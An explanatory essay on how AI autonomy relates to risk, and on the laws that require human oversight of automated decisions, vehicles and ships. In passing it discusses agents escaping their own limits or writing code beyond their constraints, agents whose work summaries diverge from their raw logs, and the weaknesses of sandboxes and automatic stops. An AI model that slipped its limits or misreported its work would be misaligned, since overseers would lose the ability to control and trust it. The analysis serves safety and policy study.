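The driver-assistance system is the least autonomous of the three, followed by the recommender and then the mapping vehicle. The mapping vehicle clearly poses the least risk to people. People could reasonably disagree about which of the other two is riskier, since they would have to weigh a few deaths against a very large number of mostly minor harms, but neither answer makes the ranking by risk match the ranking by autonomy.

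Whether copies of a system fail together matters even when the expected harm is the same. If 1,000 cars each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail. If they instead share a flaw that has a 1% chance of disabling all of them that day, the expected number is still ten, but any failure involves all 1,000 cars. A city might cope with ten failures every day but be overwhelmed by 1,000 at once. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, which might be useful in a case like this.

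In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) score the risk of AI agents in finance by separately grading impact (1 to 10), autonomy (1 to 5), and the severity of the agent's tools. An agent that only looks up information has an impact of 1, whether or not anyone watches it. An agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation has an impact of 10. This definition partly defeats the purpose of grading impact and autonomy separately, because the lack of human confirmation raises both grades. A company that used the score to test whether autonomy increases risk would therefore be partly assuming the answer.

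### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as a user gives up control to an agent, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

Their scale has five levels, based on how much an AI model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Over the next three levels, the model gains control over which of two paths the program takes, then how it uses its tools, then whether it continues to another step. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

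The paper examines how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits increase, because an agent that needs less guidance can assist with more tasks and save more time. But inaccurate output becomes more dangerous when it determines which tool the agent uses, and errors can build on one another over many steps. An agent could also leak private data or empty a bank account if it has access to them.

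Safety is the paper's greatest concern. Steps that are harmless alone might cause harm together, and an agent that can create new processes may act outside limits written for the existing ones. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. They lose that assurance when the agent can write its own code. The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy to justify these risks, and prefers semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

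In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

One reply is that this argument is about constraints more than supervision. The paper's table classifies any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include a coding agent whose user approves every command. Its written definition excludes an agent that writes code only within fixed limits, even if nobody is watching, and a mapping vehicle that spends two days alone under the ice but can't rewrite its software. The paper therefore gives a reason to limit what unsupervised agents can do, but doesn't show that someone must watch them.

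The evidence is also qualitative. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks by the ethical value involved. This method can show that greater autonomy makes new kinds of harm possible, but not how likely they are, or whether a given reduction in supervision increases expected harm once supervisors' own mistakes are counted. In at least one case, Waymo's, the crash record suggests that a system with nobody watching the road does less harm than the people it replaces.

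The missile alarm supports human control in similar circumstances, but those were unusually favourable. People had other warning systems and enough time to consult them, and the action they were considering was about as irreversible as an action can be. A driver with two seconds to react and no second source of information has neither advantage. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* would also explain the rescue differently, since a comparison between channels that hadn't failed in the same way exposed the error.

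Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the view of two other critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think existing safeguards such as audits, circuit breakers and failsafes can keep AI under control. They expect more human work to consist of monitoring, auditing and specifying tasks for AI. They think the important variable is how much power a system has, rather than how intelligent it is. Their view is partly compatible with the 2025 paper, because refusing to let an agent run unrestricted code is one way to limit its power.

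According to Mitchell and colleagues, some supporters of full autonomy argue that it could offset human error and irrationality. Others argue that artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most tasks, would have to be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers should keep some human control over such a system too. This is reasonable as long as that control has few drawbacks, but it doesn't address cases where human interventions are the main source of error.

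The argument that less supervision means more risk is strongest where an agent can remove its own limits. Every other safeguard assumes that those limits hold, so wrongly removing them could make all the safeguards fail at once, and no estimate of the average error rate would reveal that danger. The argument is much weaker as a general rule that each step away from supervision adds risk.

### Can partial supervision be the worst arrangement?

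Some researchers suspect that partial supervision can be worse than either full human control or none. Watching a machine that rarely fails is hard. Partial automation can also weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, although they remain legally accountable, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

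The error model shows how this could happen. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and an alert supervisor catches 90% of them, which leaves 50. Engineers then reduce the errors to 200. The supervisor now sees fewer problems, pays less attention and catches only 60%, which leaves 80. The improved system ends up with more errors, even before counting any correct outputs that the supervisor overturns. If the engineers reduced the errors to 20, the system would beat both earlier results without a supervisor.

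These figures are invented, and whether the dip exists in a particular job depends on how fast the catch rate falls as the machine improves. Several kinds of evidence bear on this, though none of them settles it:

- The laboratory experiments behind the lumberjack effect support the idea that catch rates fall.
- NHTSA's Autopilot files show supervision failing on real roads, but not how often.
- Waymo's record includes no supervised cars for comparison.
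- The finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that adding a person can drag down a better AI comes mostly from experiments on advice, not sudden takeovers.
- The Swedish screening trial points the other way, since its partly automated procedure did no worse than two human readers.

A direct test would compare manual driving, supervised automation and driverless operation on the same roads with similar traffic. Even then, the driverless car would probably have better sensors and a safer way to stop, so fewer crashes wouldn't show that a supervised car would be safer without supervision. Removing the person from an unchanged system helps only if that person's harmful interventions outweigh the useful ones. The case for skipping partial supervision depends on building a different machine, designed to operate without it.

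Catch rates could also fall over time even if the machine doesn't change. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that overseeing agents wears down the skills needed to oversee them. They describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans too easily, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but there is still only limited evidence that agents do lasting damage to people's judgment. The paper relies partly on self-reports and on early brain measurements of people writing essays with AI.

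### Substitutes for live supervision

Where people can't supervise a system well, designers can reduce its errors or limit the damage in other ways. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses earlier work that divides human control into design decisions before operation, operational decisions during it, and review afterwards. Each of the substitutes for supervision below changes a different part of the expected harm.

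| Substitute | When it acts | What it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted operating domain | Before and during | Error rate | The system may not notice that it has left the domain |
| Limits on permitted actions | Before and during | Severity | Permitted actions can combine harmfully |
| Reversible actions | During and after | Lasting harm | Someone must notice the error in time |
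| Automatic stops | During | Errors that continue or spread | Some failures go undetected, and stopping can be dangerous |
| Testing before release | Before | Errors that testers can find | Tests miss rare or unfamiliar conditions |
| Audit afterwards | After | Future errors | It comes too late for the people already harmed |

Restricting the racing drone's operating domain to the original track would have protected its advantage. Such restrictions work well when the boundary is easy to detect, such as the edge of a mapped city, but less well for a coding agent, because a user might ask for something unfamiliar without the user or the agent realising it.

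Limiting a system's actions can prevent harm from mistakes that no one predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "sandboxing", which restricts an agent's direct influence on the world, for example by preventing it from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. Similarly, blocking an agent from making payments keeps it from sending money to the wrong account. But these restrictions also prevent useful work, so companies will feel pressure to loosen them.

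Developers can also limit how many steps an agent takes on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, an agent would have about a 10% chance of making at least one error in ten steps and a 63% chance in 100.

It is easy to overestimate how reversible an agent's actions are. Restoring an earlier version of a file doesn't recall an email the agent sent or cancel a decision someone made because of that email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats such external effects as a separate kind of failure, with consequences that remain after the system has returned to its earlier state.

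Automatic stops act much faster than people can, and they can limit cascading failures. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that when an agent fails a check, every agent that depends on it should be suspended. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent failed, six others were suspended, and the remaining ten kept running. The simulation shows that the rule works as intended when the company knows which agents depend on which, but it gives little evidence about hidden dependencies.

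Stops also raise false alarms, especially when real dangers are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm detects 90% of the dangerous cases but also goes off in 1% of safe ones. In 10,000 cases, it gives nine real warnings and about 100 false ones. That is acceptable if a stop takes a few seconds. But if every alarm summons a person, the alarms bring back the fatigue that Kroll and Berzins describe.

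Testing gives good evidence about common errors but poor evidence about rare ones. If a system completes *n* independent test cases without an error, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A company needs 150 error-free cases to rule out a 2% error rate, but 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000. The test cases must also resemble real use. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of a flexible agent's possible actions beforehand, and that testing many-step behaviour costs much more than testing single answers.

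*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements as the agent demonstrates reliability. Operators could give an agent that sorts expense claims more autonomy after weeks of reliable work. But they couldn't rely on a track record in the same way if the agent's worst error would shut down a power station, because even years of good behaviour would be compatible with an unacceptable risk.

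Audits can find patterns that single cases don't reveal, such as a lender's software turning down women more often than men. They require good records, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log, since the two can differ. Gaube and colleagues treat this slower work as a separate layer of oversight, meant for redesigning or retraining a system, while a person working in real time corrects individual outputs.

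These methods can also make live supervision more effective by reducing what people have to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or those that affect vulnerable people, with lighter oversight for other decisions. In the first worked example, suppose software could select 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and that those 1,000 contained 160 of the 200 errors. The same reviewer, checking only those cases, would miss 64 errors and overturn about eight correct outputs. With the 40 errors in the unreviewed cases, that leaves 112 wrong outputs, compared with 178 when the reviewer checks all 10,000.

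The gain depends on how well the software identifies doubtful cases, which can't be inferred from its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

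## Laws that ask whether a person made the decision

If a bank's clerks review only the 1,000 most doubtful of 10,000 loan applications, the bank may make fewer mistakes than if they review all 10,000. But then no person decides the other 9,000 applications, and in several jurisdictions this gives those applicants extra rights and the bank extra duties.

The difficult cases for these laws involve advisory systems, where a person formally decides but may only pass on the software's answer. Suppose a credit agency's software gives a loan applicant a low score. The bank clerk handling her application sees only her name, the loan amount and the score. He has the authority to approve the loan but, like his colleagues, almost always refuses people with scores this low, and he refuses her too. Whether a person made that decision depends on which law applies.

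### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

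In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities advised that companies can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The word "solely" seems to favour the bank, since a clerk refused the loan, but under this guidance the clerk also needed that authority and competence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) protected such applicants without examining the clerk's role. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used and how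 it had weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers with low scores, so the score had a significant effect. Under this reasoning, the clerk's role in the refusal is irrelevant because he took no part in calculating the score.

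A narrower reading would have left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank had made a decision but generally didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, could say that it had decided nothing.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judgment depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. If banks refused 98% of applicants with low scores, the score would plainly count as a decision, but the court didn't say what would happen at 60%. A credit agency's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers behave. The argument about missing explanations also depends on one company calculating the score and another using it. A bank that calculates its own scores has all the information, so its clerk's contribution might matter more.

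Article 22 could change, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a proposal to weaken it had disappeared from a draft compromise between EU member states.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, as *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules* notes. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health, work or finances. Credit scoring is profiling, and the clerk had almost no other information, so his involvement probably wasn't meaningful. Ministers can also make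 regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

If the clerk fails the test, the legal consequences are lighter for a British bank than for an EU one. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the British rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards. The bank may let software refuse the loan, but it must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected that the stricter protection would remain only for decisions that use "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

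California's rules cover technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) approved them in July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*. A business falls outside the definition if a human is involved, and Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* lists what that person must do:

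- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The clerk has the authority but looks at nothing except the score, so he probably fails the second requirement. The bank could fix this by requiring clerks to study each applicant's income and debts. They could then agree with the score every time, because the definition doesn't require any particular rate of disagreement. An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions, which would have made the clerk's diligence much less important.

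Where California's rules apply, people can find out how a business used the technology to make a significant decision about them, and in some circumstances they can opt out of it. The loan applicant might have neither right, even if the clerk gave the decision no thought, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It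 Takes Effect* (2026) lists lending among the areas the law covers.

Colorado's test is the hardest of the four to avoid by adding a person to the process, because a score can materially influence a decision even if a conscientious person makes it. But the law's remedies for applicants are fairly weak. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that people can correct inaccurate information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider an adverse decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and it exempts many of the organisations most likely to use such tools.

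The table compares the clerk who follows the score with a more diligent colleague.

| Law | Operative words | Clerk sees only the score and follows it | Clerk studies the whole file and sometimes disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | "based solely on automated processing" | Applies, because the score is itself a decision | Probably doesn't apply if low scores no longer settle the outcome |
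| UK Act of 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| California's rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" | Probably applies, unless the financial exemption does | Doesn't apply |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | "materially influence" | Applies, unless the bank is exempt | Probably applies, unless the bank is exempt |

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

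Companies can escape some of these duties by adding a person to the process. The National Law Review advises that businesses in California can avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if humans are sufficiently involved. This gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer but to spend as little as possible on the review.

If a bank's clerk spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 applications, the bank pays for about 83 hours of work. Ten-minute reviews would take about 1,667 hours. If regulators can't tell the two apart, a bank that pays for the longer review is at a disadvantage. Applicants who get the short review may be worse off than with no reviewer, because they lose the rights that come with an automated decision and gain little from the review.

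British and Californian lawmakers tried to prevent this by requiring more than a person's presence. Those requirements are fairly easy to check, because a bank can document that its clerks have training, authority and access to the file. But meeting them doesn't show that the clerks catch mistakes, and none of the definitions above requires a measured catch rate. Regulators can't judge this by how often clerks disagree with the software either. The professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues often overruled a biased AI, but the AI still made them discriminate.

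Colorado's approach removes most of the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because the score still influences a refusal that a clerk signs. But it also removes a legal incentive to add a good reviewer. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by requiring effective oversight of high-risk systems, and human involvement doesn't take a system out of that class.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

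The AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but the level of autonomy doesn't determine whether the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, marking students' work and credit scoring.

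According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of listed systems because it can't change what a system is for. Software that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk whether or not a clerk exercises independent judgment, even if a credit agency runs the software and a separate bank makes the loan.

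The purpose of the loan could matter more than whether a clerk takes part in the decision. The Commission treats mortgages and consumer credit as essential services, but not travel loans or premium credit cards. A company that could show its scoring system was intended only for travel loans would avoid the high-risk class on this ground.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that meet at least one of four conditions:

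- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, without materially changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an application.

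The Commission illustrates the boundary with chatbots for officials who decide on benefits. A chatbot that answers factual questions, such as how old an applicant is, can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about eligibility is high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision. Software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is also high-risk because the flag determines who faces delay and extra scrutiny, even though a person investigates every flagged case. The Swedish screening software had a similar influence when it determined which women's scans got a second reader.

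None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Credit scoring is profiling because it evaluates a person's finances, so the provider can't claim one by describing the score as preparation for the clerk's decision.

Human involvement can still affect classification indirectly. The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a benefits official, partly because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. But classification depends on the use the provider intends, so the software wouldn't become high-risk just because an official read only the summary.

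Providers therefore have less reason to add a nominal reviewer but more reason to play down what their software does. They judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, although under the draft they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The Commission would also assess linked components together, including groups of AI agents, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a credit assessment into several harmless-looking tasks.

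Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The level of autonomy matters here, because the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice problems
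- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would struggle to meet this standard if the clerks overseeing the system saw only a name, an amount and a score.

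Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, a warning about discrimination didn't make people follow the biased AI any less than the fair one. The power to override is more concrete, but it helps only if the overseer recognises a mistake. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch.

Banks don't have to comply with these high-risk rules yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

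| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The examples about travel loans and chatbots could still change.

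### When a doctor can check the advice

In the United States, the legal status of some medical software depends on whether a clinician could check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, must work with medical information, and must support or advise health professionals. It must also be intended to let them "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

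Software that recommends an antibiotic might qualify if it shows the doctor the guideline it followed and the test results it used. Software that reads breast-screening scans can't qualify because it analyses images, even though radiologists can compare its marks with the scan.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software for time-critical decisions may fail the requirement for independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Taking time into account is sensible, because a doctor with one minute to act has little use for a detailed explanation. But Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't specified which decisions count as time-critical. The FDA will also consider how automated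 the software is, according to the National Law Review.

Exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Under the new guidance, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends just one treatment if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. On the ten-level scale from 1978, this moves the advice from about level 2 or 3 to level 4, since the doctor no longer chooses from a list.

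Developers have found the independent-review condition hard to meet. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says that the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to require disclosures "virtually impossible" to make. Developers also had to explain their software without giving away proprietary information. SCHUFA faced the same conflict when it refused to reveal how it weighted its score. Keeping a method secret may protect a company from competitors, but it also makes it harder for a doctor or clerk to judge independently.

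The FDA's test is whether doctors can check the advice, which is easier to establish before a product goes on sale than whether they will check it. But in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled many radiologists even though they could see every mammogram themselves.

### Recommenders and the size of the audience

Nobody approves a content recommender's individual selections, so a test based only on human involvement would cover almost every recommender, including one on a small hobby site. Article 22 of the GDPR rarely applies to recommenders, because seeing one video instead of another usually has no legal or similarly significant effect. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the recommenders of very large social media platforms to the AI Act's high-risk list, but the final Act left them out.

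The EU regulates recommenders mainly through the Digital Services Act of 2022, under which a platform's duties increase with its size. Online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what users see, though the smallest companies are generally exempt. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population, once the Commission has designated them as very large. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. They must also assess the risks that their services, including their recommenders, pose to society, take steps to reduce those risks, and pay for independent audits.

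These duties apply whether or not a person approves the selections. Requiring approval would be unworkable at this scale. If 45 million users each saw 100 items a day, reviewers spending one second on each item would need more than 150,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

Size is also a better guide to the harm a false rumour can cause, because a platform with more users can spread it further. But a threshold based on size misses some dangers, such as a recommender on a much smaller platform that could promote self-harm to a few thousand vulnerable teenagers. The duty to offer a version without profiling may also have little effect if users have to find and select it, since many people keep the default.

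### Green's criticism of oversight requirements

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could use discretion, and some required meaningful human input. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors.

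His second objection is that when lawmakers assume oversight works and require it, they legitimise tools that public agencies might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool and reassure critics that an official makes the final decision. When the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official for failing to stop it.

Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and decide whether to approve it. A clerk's presence would count in favour of a system only if tests showed that clerks improved its decisions.

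Some oversight requirements are still worth keeping. A clerk may notice that the credit agency has confused an applicant with someone of the same name, a mistake the software can't detect from the data it has. A person can also listen to an applicant's explanation, such as that they missed a payment because they were in hospital, and can be answerable for the decision in a way that software can't. Removing the requirements without adopting Green's stricter approval process would probably leave applicants with less protection.

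Green's criticism is strongest when a law lifts other duties because a person is involved, as California's does. It is weaker against the AI Act, which requires oversight and also sets rules on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping. Even so, a bank could cite its Article 14 procedures as proof that its lending was fair without having measured which errors its clerks caught.

Experiments on routine review also don't settle whether people should have a right to human review after a refusal. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, notes that in British law, review can determine whether a decision is solely automated and can also be a safeguard that an organisation has to provide. A reviewer who receives a complaint has a specific reason to look again, and often new information from the applicant, whereas a clerk who approves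 thousands of scores in advance has little reason to doubt any one of them.

Review on request can also take less staff time. If 150 of the bank's 10,000 applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the bank would need 50 hours, compared with 83 for a 30-second sign-off on every application. But review on request helps only people who ask for it. The applicant with the low score has to know that software influenced her refusal and that she can ask someone to reconsider it, so the right is worth little unless the bank also has to tell her.

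## Laws that ask who is in charge of the machine

A loan applicant with a low credit score may be able to have a person reconsider the refusal, but reconsidering a driverless taxi's left turn doesn't help the cyclist it hit. The cyclist needs to know who will pay for the injury, and the authorities need to know who must take the taxi off the road if it is dangerous. Rules for physical machines therefore usually name a responsible person or company instead of testing how much a person contributed to each decision.

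These laws also have to fill a gap in older law. Traffic law gives duties to a driver, and maritime law gives them to a master, the person in command of a ship. If a machine does the driver's job, nobody has the driver's duties until lawmakers assign them to someone.

### Britain's three roles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise vehicles that pass a "self-driving test". To pass, a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. The government assesses this for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city streets.

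A vehicle travels autonomously under the Act only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A driver-assistance system fails this test however well it steers, because the driver has to watch the road. The individual doesn't have to be in the car, so a driverless taxi would apparently also fail if remote staff watched the road throughout the journey, ready to brake. A service like Waymo's could still pass, because its remote assistants only answer requests.

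The government must set safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as that of "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the human benchmark in Waymo's published comparison.

The Act creates three roles:

- The **authorised self-driving entity** is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. It would normally be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must have a good reputation and sound finances.
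- The **user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who could take the controls but isn't driving, because an authorised self-driving feature is on.
- The **no-user-in-charge operator** is a licensed organisation that oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. It is generally responsible for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them.

Section 47 of the Automated Vehicles Act (UK Parliament, 2024) protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds while the user is reading, the user commits no speeding offence. The most important exception concerns a "transition demand", the car's request that the user take over within a set period.

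| Situation | Who controls the car | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Feature off | The driver | The driver |
| Feature on | The car | The authorised entity |
| Car has asked the user to take over, and the period is running | The car | The authorised entity |
| Period has ended, and the user hasn't taken over | The car, which must deal with the situation safely | The user loses the protection, but the entity still answers for how the car copes |
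| User has taken over | The driver | The driver |

The government must set requirements to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take control. Users with disabilities must also be able to notice the request. If the car fails to detect a danger and so never makes a request, the user keeps the protection, and the company has to explain the failure.

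The government can fine the authorised entity, order it to correct the problem, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation, but the entity doesn't take on the driver's criminal liability for each traffic offence. A single traffic infraction is enough to justify suspension. A company that hides safety information commits a crime, which is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. Individual managers can also be liable.

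Injured people don't have to wait for the outcome of such a case. An earlier Act, from 2018, confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of crashes involving automated vehicles, according to *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. The cyclist can therefore claim from an insurer without first proving which company's software was at fault.

The 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. NHTSA raised that concern about the name "Autopilot". Most of the new system is not yet operating. Sections 46 and 47 did not take effect when the Act passed, and the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

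### International approval and American crash reports

Many countries accept each other's vehicle approvals under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It originally limited them to 60 kilometres an hour, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. The car must check that the driver is available, and it must bring itself to a stop if the driver ignores a request to take over. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to stop, and at 130 kilometres an hour it covers about 360 metres in that time.

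The regulation also requires a recorder that logs when the system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when the driver did so. Without those records, a rule that moves responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer would be hard to enforce, because each could claim that the other had control.

A separate regulation, No. 171, covers driver assistance systems, which must check that the driver remains engaged. The driver stays responsible throughout. UN negotiators have also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general and planned to vote on it in June 2026. It relies less on fixed technical limits and more on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after release.

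The United States doesn't take part in this system of mutual approval, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. But NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The requirement applies if the driving software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so handing control back a second before impact doesn't exempt a company from reporting.

NHTSA's order requires companies to report more kinds of crashes for automated driving systems than for driver assistance. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they must report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sets off an airbag, within five days for either kind of system. They must report minor crashes with more than $1,000 of damage only if an automated driving system was involved.

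The difference makes some sense, since a driverless car has no driver to report a crash, and its operator nearly always knows when one happens. But it also means that counting the reports would exaggerate the share of crashes that involve driverless cars.

### The ship's master ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code) in May 2026. The text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Governments could apply the code voluntarily from 1 July 2026. Under the timetable IMO (2026) published with the announcement, member states will gain experience with the voluntary version, adopt a mandatory one by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

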